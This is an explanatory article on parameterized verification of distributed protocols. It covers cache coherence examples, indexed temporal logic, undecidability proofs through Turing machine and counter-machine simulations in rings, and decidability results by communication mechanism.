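# Parameterized verification: proving a system correct for any number of agents

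## What does it mean to verify a system for every number of agents?

Parameterized verification is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove programs and circuits correct. It deals with systems in which many copies of one program run side by side, and aims to prove such a system correct for every number of copies, n, which is called the parameter. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) includes among its examples the classical algorithms for electing a leader among computers, the protocols that keep processor caches consistent, multithreaded programs, networks of cars and robot-like swarms. The copies are usually called processes, or agents in systems of robots or software that acts on its own.

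Model checking, the standard automatic method, explores every situation that a finite system can get into. This is stronger than testing, because a test run follows only one course of events. But a model checker handles one system size at a time. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* (Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues) describes the traditional practice as fixing the number of agents, say at n = 4, and looking for bugs there. Larger systems soon take far more time and memory to check. If each agent has three possible states, four agents have 81 joint states and twenty have about 3.5 billion. *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2000) gives these limits of time and memory as the reason engineers check only small systems, and so cannot vouch for larger ones.

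Checking a system with 2, 3 and 4 agents can miss a fault that appears only with more. Suppose every agent starts at the foot of a ladder and may move only once, either onto rung 1 at any time or onto a higher rung if another agent is standing on the rung just below. Reaching rung 5 takes five agents, one for each rung, so the claim "no agent ever reaches rung 5" is true for two, three and four agents but false for five. On a ladder of a hundred rungs, the same claim about the top rung is true until there are a hundred agents.

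### A cache protocol with three states

In a computer with several processors, each processor keeps copies of memory blocks in a small, fast cache. A cache coherence protocol has to ensure that a read always returns the last value written, even when there are multiple copies of a block. Delzanno's *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Cache Coherence Protocols* models several real protocols, including the four-state protocol from the University of Illinois. Leaving out one of its states gives a toy version small enough to run by hand.

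Each agent is a cache, and the protocol concerns a single block of memory. A cache is *invalid* if it has no usable copy, *shared* if it has a clean copy that others may have too, and *modified* if it has changed the block, so its copy is the only current one. The triple (i, s, m) gives the number of caches in each state. All n caches start invalid, so the initial triple is (n, 0, 0). The protocol has two rules.

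- Read: one invalid cache becomes shared, and every modified cache becomes shared. If i ≥ 1, then (i, s, m) → (i − 1, s + m + 1, 0).
- Write: one invalid or shared cache becomes modified, and all others become invalid. If i + s ≥ 1, then (i, s, m) → (n − 1, 0, 1).

The system is in a bad state if m ≥ 2, meaning at least two caches hold conflicting versions of the block, or if m ≥ 1 and s ≥ 1, meaning one cache has changed the block while another still holds the old copy.

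With n = 3, one read takes the system from (3, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 0), and a second takes it to (1, 2, 0). If one of the two sharing caches then writes, the other loses its copy and the state becomes (2, 0, 1). If an invalid cache then reads, the modified cache passes on its data and drops to shared, which returns the system to (1, 2, 0). None of the states on this path is bad.

The protocol breaks if we add a third rule that lets a shared cache turn modified silently, without any effect on the others: if s ≥ 1, then (i, s, m) → (i, s − 1, m + 1). The Illinois protocol does permit a silent change to modified, but only from its fourth state, *valid-exclusive*, in which a cache has the only cached copy and there are no others to invalidate. With three caches, the new rule leads from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 1, 1) and then to (1, 0, 2), both of which are bad. Two caches are enough to show the fault: (2,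 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 2, 0) → (0, 1, 1). A check with a single cache would miss it, because a silent write does no harm when there are no other caches.

### Templates, instances and the question itself

Every agent of one kind runs the same finite program, called the *process template*. Formally, it is a finite automaton with a finite set of local states, an initial state, and transitions that are each either an internal move or an act of communication. The cache template has three local states. *Parameterized model checking of rendezvous systems* (Aminof, Kotek and colleagues, 2017) allows several templates in one system, provided their number is fixed. German and Sistla's *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* is an early study of a common arrangement of this sort, with one control process, the *leader* or *controller*, and any number of identical users.

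Agents in these models normally have no names, and n does not occur in their code. This limits what they can compute. If a program may contain an instruction such as "if you are not the last, send x to your right-hand neighbour", the copies no longer run quite the same code, and Esparza shows that they gain a great deal of computing power. For many purposes anonymity does no harm, and sometimes it is desirable. For example, cars that exchange traffic news have to report their positions, and Esparza observes that an identifier would make it possible to track them.

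A *topology* is a graph that shows which agents can communicate. In a *clique*, every agent can communicate with every other; in a *ring*, each agent has one neighbour on either side; in a *star*, all communication goes through a central agent. An *instance* of size n is the system with one copy of the template at each of the n points of such a graph. A *configuration* of an instance gives the current local state of every agent, and a *run* is a sequence of configurations in which each follows from the one before by a permitted step.

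The triple (i, s, m) represents a configuration compactly as a *counter vector*, which gives the number of agents in each local state. Three caches have 27 configurations if the agents are told apart, but only ten counter vectors. As Delzanno notes, counts can express that some two caches are both modified, but not that two particular caches, say the third and the seventh, are. Counts are enough for a clique of anonymous agents, but they may not be for a ring, where it matters which agents are adjacent.

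The *parameterized model checking problem* is defined for a fixed family of topologies, such as all cliques or all rings. Given a template and a specification, the task is to decide whether the instance of every size satisfies the specification. An algorithm decides the problem if it stops on every input with the correct yes-or-no answer. No such algorithm exists for unrestricted systems.

### How agents communicate

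Much of the theory depends on what an agent can do to the others, or learn from them, in a single step. These are the usual possibilities.

- In *token passing*, agents interact only by handing a token to a neighbour, and in the basic version exactly one agent holds it at any time. The token may be a bare marker, or it may be a *valued* token, which carries data that its holder can change.
- In a *rendezvous*, exactly two agents move together, one sending a message and the other receiving it. The sender cannot choose its partner, and it has to wait if no neighbour is ready to receive.
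- In a *broadcast*, one agent sends and all others react at the same instant, each in the way the template prescribes for its current state. Ethernet and Java's notifyAll method work roughly like this.
- A *disjunctive guard* is a condition on a move: some other agent must be in one of the listed states. The ladder uses guards of this kind, since a climber needs somebody on the rung below.
- A *conjunctive guard* requires all other agents to be in listed states. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a writer who may lock a file only while every other agent is idle or still waiting.
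- A *shared store without a lock* is one variable with finitely many possible values, which agents read and write one at a time. Nothing prevents an agent from overwriting a value before anyone has read it.
- A *shared store with a lock* makes an agent acquire the lock before it reads or writes, and shuts out the rest until it lets go. Agents can then agree to leave a value in place until somebody has taken it, which is enough to imitate a rendezvous.

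Both rules of the cache protocol are broadcasts. In a write, the sender becomes modified and every listener becomes invalid. In a read, the sender becomes shared, modified listeners become shared, and the other listeners stay as they are. The faulty extra rule is an internal move, so the other caches get no signal.

### What one can ask

A *safety* property says that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property says that something good eventually happens. A finite run is enough to refute a safety property, as the four configurations of the two-cache failure did, but refuting a liveness property takes an infinite run. For example, the claim that every cache eventually gets a copy of the block fails with three caches if the first and second take turns writing forever. The third cache then stays invalid throughout, even though the protocol never does anything unsafe. Results about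 liveness therefore often assume some form of fairness, for instance that the token in a ring keeps moving.

Safety questions about crowds often reduce to *coverability*, the question of whether some instance can reach a configuration with at least given numbers of agents in given states. The cache protocol is unsafe exactly if some instance can cover (0, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 1). "At least" is the right condition here because adding agents to a bad configuration leaves it bad.

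*Reachability* is the question of whether a system can reach a configuration with an exact number of agents in each state. The number of agents in an instance never changes, so a single target such as (0, 3, 0) concerns only the instance of size three. The question becomes parameterized when the target leaves a number open, for example if we ask whether some instance can get all its agents into the shared state at once. (Here the answer is yes for every n, after n reads.) With even one agent in the wrong state, the configuration no longer matches the target, so reachability behaves quite differently from coverability. Bloem and colleagues report the same two problems in work on ad hoc radio networks, where they are called COVER (can some agent reach a given state?) and TARGET (can all agents be in it simultaneously?).

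To state properties precisely, the field uses *indexed temporal logic*. Ordinary temporal logic has the operators G, "at all times", F, "at some time", and U, "until", along with A, "on every run", and E, "on some run". The indexed version adds quantifiers over agents. Mutual exclusion, the requirement that no two agents are ever in their critical sections together, becomes

∀i ≠ j. A G ¬(critical_i ∧ critical_j)

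and the safety of the cache protocol becomes

∀i ≠ j. A G ¬(modified_i ∧ (modified_j ∨ shared_j)).

Neither formula mentions n, so each can serve as the specification for every system size. Quantifiers over agents normally come at the front of the formula, as in COVER, which is written ∃i. E F q_i. In TARGET, "at some time, all agents are in q", the quantifier comes after the temporal operators. Quantifiers are normally restricted to the front because, as Aminof and colleagues recall, the problem is undecidable if they may appear anywhere, even for agents that never communicate.

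The logic also normally goes without X, the "next step" operator. One objection to it is that time in these models advances by one step whenever any agent moves. A formula about one agent would then depend, through X, on the private moves of the others. The more serious trouble is that X lets a formula count. Take a one-way ring in which the only possible move is to pass the token on, and consider the claim that whoever holds the token lacks it after one, two and three steps and holds it again after four:

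∀i. A G (token_i → X ¬token_i ∧ XX ¬token_i ∧ XXX ¬token_i ∧ XXXX token_i).

This formula is true in a ring of four agents and in no other ring. If we allowed such formulas, we could hardly predict the behaviour of large instances from that of small ones, and we could not hope for a *cutoff*, a size beyond which nothing new can go wrong. Without X, a formula cannot distinguish a run from the same run with some of its configurations repeated. Aminof and Rubin (2016) call this stuttering-insensitive, which is the usual term.

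### One finite search for each n

For any fixed n, most coordination protocols can in principle be verified by exhaustive search, because they use only a few flags, or numbers no larger than n, and so have finitely many configurations. Esparza explains that this does not contradict Rice's theorem, by which every non-trivial question about a program's behaviour is undecidable, because the theorem concerns programs whose variables range over infinitely many values.

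Checking the system for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on would eventually find any violation of a safety property, since each violation occurs at some particular size. But if there is no violation, the procedure never stops. Together, the instances form one system with infinitely many configurations, and Aminof and Rubin stress that this holds even when the template is fixed in advance.

A person can prove by hand that the three-state protocol is safe for every number of caches. The counter vectors that n ≥ 2 caches can reach are (n − s, s, 0), for s from 0 to n, and (n − 1, 0, 1). A read takes a vector of the first kind to another of the same kind, a write takes either kind to (n − 1, 0, 1), and a read from there gives (n − 2, 2, 0). None of these vectors is bad, and no bad vector exists for a single cache. But somebody had to notice the pattern, and the argument works only for this template. An algorithm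 for the parameterized problem would have to reach the right verdict from the template alone, for every template in its class.

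## Why can no algorithm answer this for every protocol?

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every template, whether all its instances are correct. The undecidability comes from asking about all the instances at once. Each instance is finite, so the result does not follow from Rice's theorem.

A construction in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) shows why no algorithm can do this. Given any program that needs no input, instance n runs it for at most n steps and then, if the program has not halted, does nothing more. The specification is that the program never halts. Each instance is easy to check by running it for n steps. But the specification holds for every n exactly if the program runs forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

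Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer (2019), in *On the Verification of Livelock-Freedom and Self-Stabilization on Parameterized Rings*, state Apt and Kozen's result more sharply. For specifications in linear temporal logic, which describes single runs, the problem is Π⁰₁-complete, meaning it is exactly as hard as recognising the programs that never halt. Checking one size after another never confirms a correct system, and Π⁰₁-completeness implies that no other procedure can confirm them all.

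In the time-limit example, n is part of the program. In the systems considered here, n is only the number of copies, so proving undecidability requires showing that the copies alone can supply unlimited memory.

### A row of agents as a tape

Esparza sketches a short proof that uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine is always in one of finitely many control states, and its head is always on one cell of a tape, where each cell holds one symbol. At each step, the machine looks up its control state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the next control state, and the direction to move the head by one cell.

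The agents are arranged in a row, and each represents one tape cell. An agent's local state records the symbol in its cell, whether the head is there, and, if so, the control state. Each of these has finitely many possible values, so the template is a finite automaton.

1. The first agent hands the input down the row, symbol by symbol, which takes some extra local states but no more of them in a longer row. The other cells stay blank. The first agent then takes the head and the initial control state.
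2. The agent with the head looks up its symbol and control state in the table, which is part of the template, and replaces the symbol.
3. It clears its flag and sends the new control state to its left or right neighbour, as the table directs.
4. The neighbour sets its own flag, stores the control state, and carries on from step 2.
5. If the head would have to leave the row, the simulation stops for good.

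If the machine accepts its input, it uses some finite number N of cells to do so. Every row of N or more agents then reaches a configuration in which one agent holds an accepting control state. If the machine does not accept, no row reaches such a configuration. The safety property "no agent ever holds an accepting control state" is therefore true at every size exactly when the machine does not accept its input. An algorithm that decided this property for all templates would also decide acceptance for all Turing machines, which is impossible.

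The proof also shows why checking a few more sizes does not work in general. Even a machine with only a few control states can use a million cells before it accepts. The corresponding template is then correct in every row of up to 999,999 agents and faulty in every longer one. No computable function can give, for every template, a size at which it is safe to stop checking, because such a function would make the problem decidable.

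### Two counters in a ring

Agents in a row can talk to both neighbours. Agents in a one-way ring with a single token can do much less, but the problem is still undecidable if the token carries a value. Suzuki proved this in 1988 by simulating Turing machines with a token that can take several values. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in *On Reasoning about Rings* (2003) that two values are enough.

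Bloem and colleagues write that undecidability proofs typically simulate a *two-counter machine*, a program with two counters that hold nonnegative integers. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero and branch on the result. These machines can compute whatever a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts.

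The agent that starts with the token becomes the controller, and its local state records which instruction the machine has reached. Every other agent stores two bits, one for each counter. A counter's value is the number of agents whose bit for it is 1. To add one to a counter, the controller writes "add" and the counter's number on the token and sends it around the ring. The first agent with a 0 for that counter changes it to 1 and replaces the message with "done". Subtraction works the same way with 0 and 1 swapped. To test whether a counter is zero, the controller sends "any?", and the first agent with a 1 for that counter replaces the message with "yes". If "any?" comes back unchanged, the counter is zero.

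The table traces a ring of four agents: the controller, then A, B and C. At the start, counter 1 is 1 because A holds a 1 for it, and counter 2 is 0.

| Command | A | B | C | Back at the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to counter 1 (bits 1, 0, 0) | has a 1, passes on "add" | changes 0 to 1, passes on "done" | passes on "done" | "done": counter 1 is now 2 |
| Test counter 2 for zero (bits 0, 0, 0) | passes on "any?" | passes on "any?" | passes on "any?" | "any?": counter 2 is zero |
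| Test counter 1 for zero (bits 1, 1, 0) | has a 1, passes on "yes" | passes on "yes" | passes on "yes" | "yes": counter 1 is not zero |

Four agents can store at most 3 in each counter. When counter 1 is full, the next "add" returns unchanged, and the controller stops executing instructions and only keeps the token moving. A ring that is too small therefore never reaches the halting state by mistake. A counter grows by at most one per step, so a ring of n + 1 agents can simulate at least n steps. If the machine halts, every large enough ring reaches the halting state, and if the machine runs forever, no ring does. The specification ∀i. A G ¬halt_i thus holds at every size exactly if the machine never halts.

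A token with only the values 0 and 1 can convey commands if the commands are numbered. On each lap with a 0, every agent adds one to a command number in its local state. A lap with a 1 signals that the command will run on the next lap. During that next lap, the token's value is 1 until an agent responds and 0 afterwards. All the agents then reset their command numbers.

### What the proofs depend on

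Both proofs need an unlimited supply of agents because the agents serve as the memory. If there were at most a thousand agents, a finite number of finite searches would answer every question, though they might require an impractical amount of computation.

They also rely on the order of the agents. A lap of the ring is a reliable zero test because it visits every agent once and ends where it began. In an anonymous clique with rendezvous, the controller can ask for an agent with a 1, but if no answer comes, it cannot tell whether no agent has a 1 or the agents that do have not moved yet. Esparza concludes that a crowd needs identities to reach full Turing power, since coverability is decidable for anonymous crowds even if they can broadcast. That decidability result covers only safety. Bloem and colleagues list liveness under broadcast as undecidable, along with protocols that mix disjunctive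 and conjunctive guards.

Other mechanisms can replace a ring. In *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026), a counter's value is the number of agents at a certain location in the template, and the agents test for zero using counts of received messages. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) gives the agents shared counters that they can test directly. All n participants in the simulation carry out each step, so a counter that should hold v holds n·v, which is zero exactly when v is. The reduction in this paper uses more shared counters for larger machines, and it is open whether the problem stays undecidable with a fixed number of them.

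The problem can be undecidable even without a special agent. Suzuki's proof uses a distinguished machine that starts when it sees a symbol reserved for it, but Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer studied rings in which all agents follow the same rules and may start in any state. They asked whether such a ring can have a *livelock*, an infinite run that never reaches a legitimate configuration. Each agent can read its predecessor's value and changes its own by a fixed deterministic rule. If we write the successive values in a grid, with a column for each agent and a row for each wave of changes passing round the ring, every new value depends on the one to its left and the one above it. A livelock then corresponds to a repeating pattern of square tiles whose edges must match. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a pattern exists, so freedom from livelock is undecidable too.

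### Taking the data off the token

If the token in the one-way ring carries no data, agents cannot tell "add" from "any?", and an agent with a 1 cannot reply. It could hold the token longer, but agents move at arbitrary speeds, so the others could learn nothing from the delay. The construction then no longer works, and the problem becomes decidable for specifications with their quantifiers at the front and without X. Emerson and Namjoshi showed in *Reasoning about Rings* (1995) that checking a few small rings is enough in this case.

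Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, found that decidability depends on whether agents can choose what to communicate. Verification remains decidable when the token carries a value if an agent holding the token can always go on to send any of the values, whatever state it is in, and a matching condition holds for receiving. The value then conveys no message, because the sender cannot commit to one.

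Agents can also communicate by choosing which way to send the token. Aminof and colleagues consider two-way rings in which the token has no value, but agents can choose which way to send it and which side to accept it from. As before, the agent that starts with the token is the controller and the others hold the bits. Each time the token goes round clockwise, each agent advances its stored command number by one. When the controller sends the token counterclockwise, the agents try to execute the command. An agent that can do so sends the token back the way it came, and the agents in between pass it along.

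A, B and C stand in clockwise order from the controller, so a token sent counterclockwise reaches C first. Suppose again that only A has a 1 for counter 1. To add one to this counter, the controller selects the command and sends the token to C, which changes its 0 to 1 and sends the token straight back. To test whether counter 2 is zero, the controller sends the token counterclockwise again. C, B and A all have a 0 for this counter, so they pass the token on and it reaches the controller from A's side. The controller learns the answer from the side on which the token returns. After a zero result, it sends the token around clockwise once more so that the agents can end the command.

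This makes the problem undecidable even for specifications that quantify over a single agent. An agent that notices the direction, but cannot steer the token or refuse it from one side, does not cause this difficulty. If agents control only the sending or only the receiving direction, Aminof and colleagues still prove the problem undecidable on other, specially designed graphs. Memory agents there must guess which command they have received, and the specification disregards every run with a wrong guess. It does so by referring to nine special agents: the controller and, for each counter, four that stand for the possible replies "zero", "not zero", "incremented" and "decremented".

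Restricting a system to a bare token without directions does not always make verification decidable. For some contrived families of graphs, verification is undecidable even for one fixed template if the specification may use any number of quantifiers.

### What remains possible

Undecidability applies to a whole class of templates, so a particular protocol can still be proved correct, as in the hand proof for the three-state cache protocol. But no automatic method can finish with the right answer for every template in the class.

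A verification method can give up the guarantee of finishing. The crudest such method searches one size after another, but there are much faster ones for particular kinds of fault. Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer wrote Prop, a program that looks for the repeating patterns behind livelocks without exploring the configurations of any ring. On a regular laptop, it constructed livelocks in rings of several hundred agents in a fraction of a second. Prop searches only up to a chosen bound, so if it finds nothing, a livelock with a larger pattern is still possible.

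A method can also finish every time but sometimes answer "unknown". Such methods typically replace the system with a simpler one that permits all of the original's runs and perhaps others. If the simpler system has no bad run, the original is safe at every size. If it has one, the question stays open, because the original may not permit that run. *Counting Abstraction and Decidability for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (Bozga, Iosif and colleagues, 2025) simplifies in this way, by counting the agents in each state, because reachability and coverability are undecidable for the networks it studies.

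A third option is to restrict the class of systems, for instance to rings whose token carries no value or to anonymous agents checked only for safety properties. Within a suitable class, an algorithm can always finish with the correct answer, but someone must first show that the protocol belongs to that class.

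## How does the way agents communicate change what can be decided?

The undecidability proofs for rows and rings relied on agents having fixed neighbours. Agents in an anonymous clique have no order, and much more is decidable. How much depends on how the agents communicate. Esparza classifies the means of communication according to who is certain to receive a message and whether a crowd whose agents all start in the same state can produce a leader.

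### Who receives a message, and who can lead

A broadcast is certain to reach every agent. Rendezvous and a store with a lock can guarantee one recipient, while a store without a lock cannot guarantee any. Neither rendezvous nor a lock can simulate a broadcast, because the agents cannot detect that one of them has not reacted.

A template produces a leader if it has a state q2 that one agent can reach but that two agents never occupy together, in a crowd of any size. Under broadcast, two transitions from the initial state q1 are enough:

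- an agent in q1 may broadcast the message a and move to q2;
- an agent in q1 that receives a moves to q3.

With five agents in q1, one broadcast moves the sender to q2 and the other four to q3, so no agent is left in q1 to broadcast again. With a lock, all agents try to acquire it, and the first to succeed writes "we have a leader" into the store before releasing it.

With rendezvous, a protocol that lets one agent reach q2 cannot keep a second agent out for every number of agents. Suppose that n agents have a run that ends with one of them in q2. If 2n agents are split into two halves and each half performs that run by itself, two agents end up in q2. The halves do not disturb each other because a rendezvous changes only the two agents that take part in it.

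A similar copycat argument works for a store without a lock. Each agent gets a double that repeats each of its moves immediately afterwards. If the agent has just read a value, the value is still there for the double to read, and if it has just written one, writing it again changes nothing. Disjunctive guards also allow copying, because the agent that satisfied the guard is still in place when the double moves. The argument fails under broadcast, because a message sent by an original also moves the doubles, and vice versa. It also fails under conjunctive guards. For example, "move from q1 to q2 if all other agents are in q1" lets exactly one agent through, so its double cannot follow.

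A designer can also put a leader into the system from the start, like the controller in German and Sistla's model. This can make verification far harder.

### The map for anonymous cliques

The table below covers cliques of finite-state agents. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Ackermannian means that the time or memory needed grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The liveness column covers properties of single runs. Bloem and colleagues report that the problem is undecidable, even for rendezvous, if specifications can also describe branching between runs.

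| Communication | Certain to receive | Leader from a uniform crowd | Coverability | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | everyone | yes | decidable, Ackermannian | undecidable |
| Store with a lock | someone | yes | EXPSPACE-complete | decidable |
| Rendezvous, leader present from the start | someone | not needed | EXPSPACE-complete | decidable |
| Rendezvous, no leader | someone | no | polynomial time | decidable |
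| Store without a lock, leader present from the start | nobody | not needed | NP-complete | decidable |
| Store without a lock, no leader | nobody | no | polynomial time | decidable |
| Disjunctive guards, no leader | no messages | no | polynomial time | decidable |
| Conjunctive guards | no messages | yes | decidable with restrictions | decidable with restrictions |
| Both kinds of guard | no messages | yes | undecidable | undecidable |

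Esparza interprets the coverability results as a measure of what a crowd can compute. If coverability is hard for some class of problems, then for any problem in that class one can build a template in which an agent signals the answer "yes" by entering the "unsafe" state. Higher complexity therefore means that crowds are harder to verify but can compute more.

The rows for stores follow the rows for rendezvous because a controller can simulate the store, treating each read or write as a rendezvous, while also holding the leader's state. German and Sistla gave a liveness procedure for one controller and many users that takes doubly exponential time. They also showed that if only fair runs count, the problem becomes as hard as exact reachability in vector addition systems, which is Ackermannian. These systems are sets of nonnegative counters that change by adding fixed vectors.

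Removing the lock makes verification computationally easier because the agents can no longer be used to store exact counts. With rendezvous, a leader can pass a value to exactly n agents, so it can store the number n by putting that many agents in some state. With an unlocked store, a writer cannot control how many agents read the value, so a crowd of any size behaves like a fixed collection of automata, one for each value the store can hold.

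Disjunctive guards reduce to rendezvous because a guarded move is a rendezvous in which the partner stays in its state. Conjunctive guards must let an agent stay in its initial state for any length of time, and an agent in that state must never block another agent.

### Leaderless rendezvous: saturating the set of reachable states

German and Sistla's polynomial procedure for leaderless crowds turns the copycat argument into an algorithm. It builds a set of local states, each of which can hold any number of agents. The set starts with only the initial state. If an agent can move from a state in the set to a new state, either by itself or by a rendezvous with a partner whose state is also in the set, the procedure adds the new state. It stops when there are no more states to add, which takes at most as many rounds as the template has states.

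Take a template with the states *idle*, *ready*, *paired* and *alarm*, in which all agents start idle.

- An idle agent may become ready by itself.
- A ready agent may send "hello" to an idle one. The sender becomes paired and the receiver becomes ready.
- A paired agent may send "done" to another paired one. The sender becomes idle and the receiver goes to alarm.

An agent can reach alarm if there are enough agents, and here the minimum is three. The set starts as {idle}, and the internal move adds ready. "Hello" needs a ready sender and an idle receiver, both now in the set, so it adds paired. "Done" needs two paired agents at once. There can be two because paired is in the set, so "done" adds alarm. With three agents, A becomes ready and greets B, B greets C, and A then sends "done" to B. Two agents are not enough, because once A is paired and B is ready, no idle agent is left for B to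 greet.

The procedure works without counting agents because separate runs can be combined. If one group has a run that ends with an agent in state A, and another has a run that ends with an agent in state B, the two groups can run side by side as one larger group that ends with both states occupied. Combining more copies of these runs puts any number of agents in each state. Leaderless rendezvous therefore cannot guarantee mutual exclusion, because if one agent can reach the critical section, two can be there together in a large enough group.

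For liveness, German and Sistla also determine which transitions an agent can take infinitely often. A group of agents that runs forever must return to some configuration. Between the two visits, as many agents must enter each state as leave it, and each message must be sent as many times as it is received. These conditions are linear equations, which can be solved in polynomial time.

In the example no agent leaves the alarm state, so in a balanced cycle none can enter it. Then there are no "done" messages, so no agent leaves the paired state, and by the same reasoning no other move can occur. Every run of the template therefore halts, whatever the number of agents. If we add an internal reset move from alarm to idle, the equations have a nonzero solution: two "hello" messages, one "done" and one reset. The move from idle to ready still has the value zero, so it can occur only finitely often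 in any run.

The procedure uses the transitions that can recur to build an automaton that accepts exactly the behaviours of a single agent across systems of all sizes, then compares the automaton with the specification. The procedure's running time is polynomial in the size of the template and exponential in the length of the formula.

### Testing for zero

With broadcast, safety is decidable but liveness is not, because of how a leader can test a counter for zero. Suppose a leader runs a two-counter machine, and the value of each counter is the number of agents in a certain state, A for one counter and B for the other. The other agents wait in a pool. The leader adds and subtracts by rendezvous, which broadcast can imitate. It cannot observe that A is empty, so it guesses. To check the guess "not zero", it attempts a rendezvous with an agent in A. If it guesses "zero", it broadcasts the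 guess, and every agent in A moves permanently to a dead state. A correct guess of zero removes no agents from the simulation, but a wrong one removes at least one, and the leader continues without detecting the error.

After a wrong guess, the leader may reach the halting instruction even if the machine never halts, so the usual undecidability proof fails for safety. The proof can be adapted to liveness. Whenever the leader reaches the halting instruction, it broadcasts a restart, which returns all living agents to the pool, and begins again. The liveness question is whether some crowd allows the leader to restart infinitely often. A crowd of n agents can survive at most n − 1 wrong guesses of zero, so if the leader restarts infinitely often, every guess after some restart is correct, and the machine halts. Conversely, if the machine halts, a large enough crowd can repeat the correct run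 forever. An algorithm for this liveness question would therefore solve the halting problem.

Esparza, Finkel and Mayr (1999), in *On the Verification of Broadcast Protocols*, proved that even whether a broadcast protocol has an infinite run is undecidable. They also showed that a search backwards from the bad configurations always terminates, which makes safety decidable. Bloem and colleagues report that safety is also decidable and liveness undecidable for *asynchronous rendezvous*, in which one agent receives the message if any can, and the sender proceeds either way.

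Allowing both conjunctive and disjunctive guards makes the zero test exact, and then even safety is undecidable. The leader passes the test only if no other agent is in A, which is a conjunctive guard. To add one to the counter, the leader enters a state "add". An agent from the pool may answer if some agent is in "add" and no other agent is answering. The leader acknowledges the answer, the answering agent moves to A, and the leader continues once no agent is answering. No step involves a guess, so the halting state is reachable if and only if the machine halts.

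Emerson and Kahlon (2003), in *Model Checking Guarded Protocols*, classified every combination of the two kinds of guard, both kinds of rendezvous, and broadcast by whether verification is decidable. It remains decidable for disjunctive guards with rendezvous, but adding broadcast to guards usually makes it undecidable. Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*, looked for usable exceptions because applications that coordinate through a consensus protocol need all agents to move together, and only under conditions on the global state. They identified conditions on such systems under which reachability remains decidable.

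Restricting the template can also make broadcast protocols easier to verify. Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2024), in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols*, considered templates in which no state allows an agent both to send and to receive. Checking whether some agent can reach a given state is Ackermann-hard in general but takes polynomial time for these templates. Checking whether a whole configuration can be covered becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning it needs only polynomial memory but is as hard as any problem that does. The template that elects a leader by broadcast does not meet this restriction, because agents in q1 can both send and receive.

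### Networks in which a broadcast reaches only neighbours

In an ad hoc radio network, a broadcast reaches only the agents within range, the sender's neighbours in the topology. The main question is again COVER, whether some agent can reach a given state.

Bloem and colleagues report that COVER is undecidable on classes of graphs with unboundedly long paths, except cliques. Agents can use local broadcasts to isolate part of an arbitrary graph. In one protocol, two neighbours exchange a request, an acknowledgement and an "OK", and agents that receive a message out of turn go to an error state. These agents then separate a pair that completes the exchange from the rest of the network. Similarly, a network can shut down all its agents except a leader and two chains attached to it. The length of each chain limits how large a number it can store. Since the class contains networks with chains as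 long as required, the leader can run a two-counter machine. In a clique, every agent receives every broadcast, so the agents can't isolate chains.

If all paths have bounded length, COVER is decidable again, but its complexity is very high. *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems* (2026) gives the exact complexity for networks of depth at most k, which is another way of bounding path length. For each k, the problem is complete for its own class in the hierarchy of fast-growing functions, which also includes the Ackermannian class. Restricting the graphs to trees does not make the problem easier.

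Bounding the agents' behaviour instead of the graph can also make COVER decidable. *Phase-Bounded Broadcast Networks over Topologies of Communication* (2024) limits how many times an agent may alternate between sending and receiving phases. With one or two phases, COVER is decidable on arbitrary graphs and takes polynomial time on lines. With more than six phases, it is undecidable.

Unreliable broadcast makes verification easier. If any broadcast may fail to reach some of its recipients, COVER is decidable on all these graphs. It also becomes decidable whether an agent can visit a state infinitely often and whether all agents can be in a state at once, both of which are undecidable without losses. The copycat argument explains much of this, because two crowds can again perform their runs side by side when every message from one to the other may get lost. The two-transition election no longer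 works, because an agent that misses the broadcast stays in q1 and can become a second leader. Bloem and colleagues add that losing messages is equivalent to letting the agents move, which changes the graph during the run. For networks of this kind, *Liveness in Broadcast Networks* (2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for liveness, which repeats a computation until its result no longer changes, much like the saturation for rendezvous.

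These are worst-case complexities over all templates. Lossy links make verification easier but limit what designers can build, since no template can elect a unique leader by broadcast over such links.

### Agents with counters or data

Finite-state agents are a strong simplification, and Esparza describes what happens when each agent has a private counter. With broadcast or a lock, two agents are enough for undecidability. The crowd elects a leader, the leader selects a second agent, and these two simulate a two-counter machine while ignoring the other agents. Without a lock, coverability for a leaderless crowd is only NP-complete, even if each agent has a stack, which is more powerful than a counter. With one leader, coverability becomes PSPACE-complete.

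Shared counters behave differently from private ones. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* considers two questions about agents whose shared counters start at zero: whether one agent can reach a given final state, and whether all agents can be in that state at the same time. Its undecidability result depends on having both several counters and a test for zero, and the problems become easy if either is missing.

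| Shared counters | One agent in the final state | All agents in the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Several, with zero tests | undecidable | undecidable |
| One, with zero tests | NL-complete | polynomial time |
| One, without zero tests | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| Several, without zero tests | P-complete | polynomial time |

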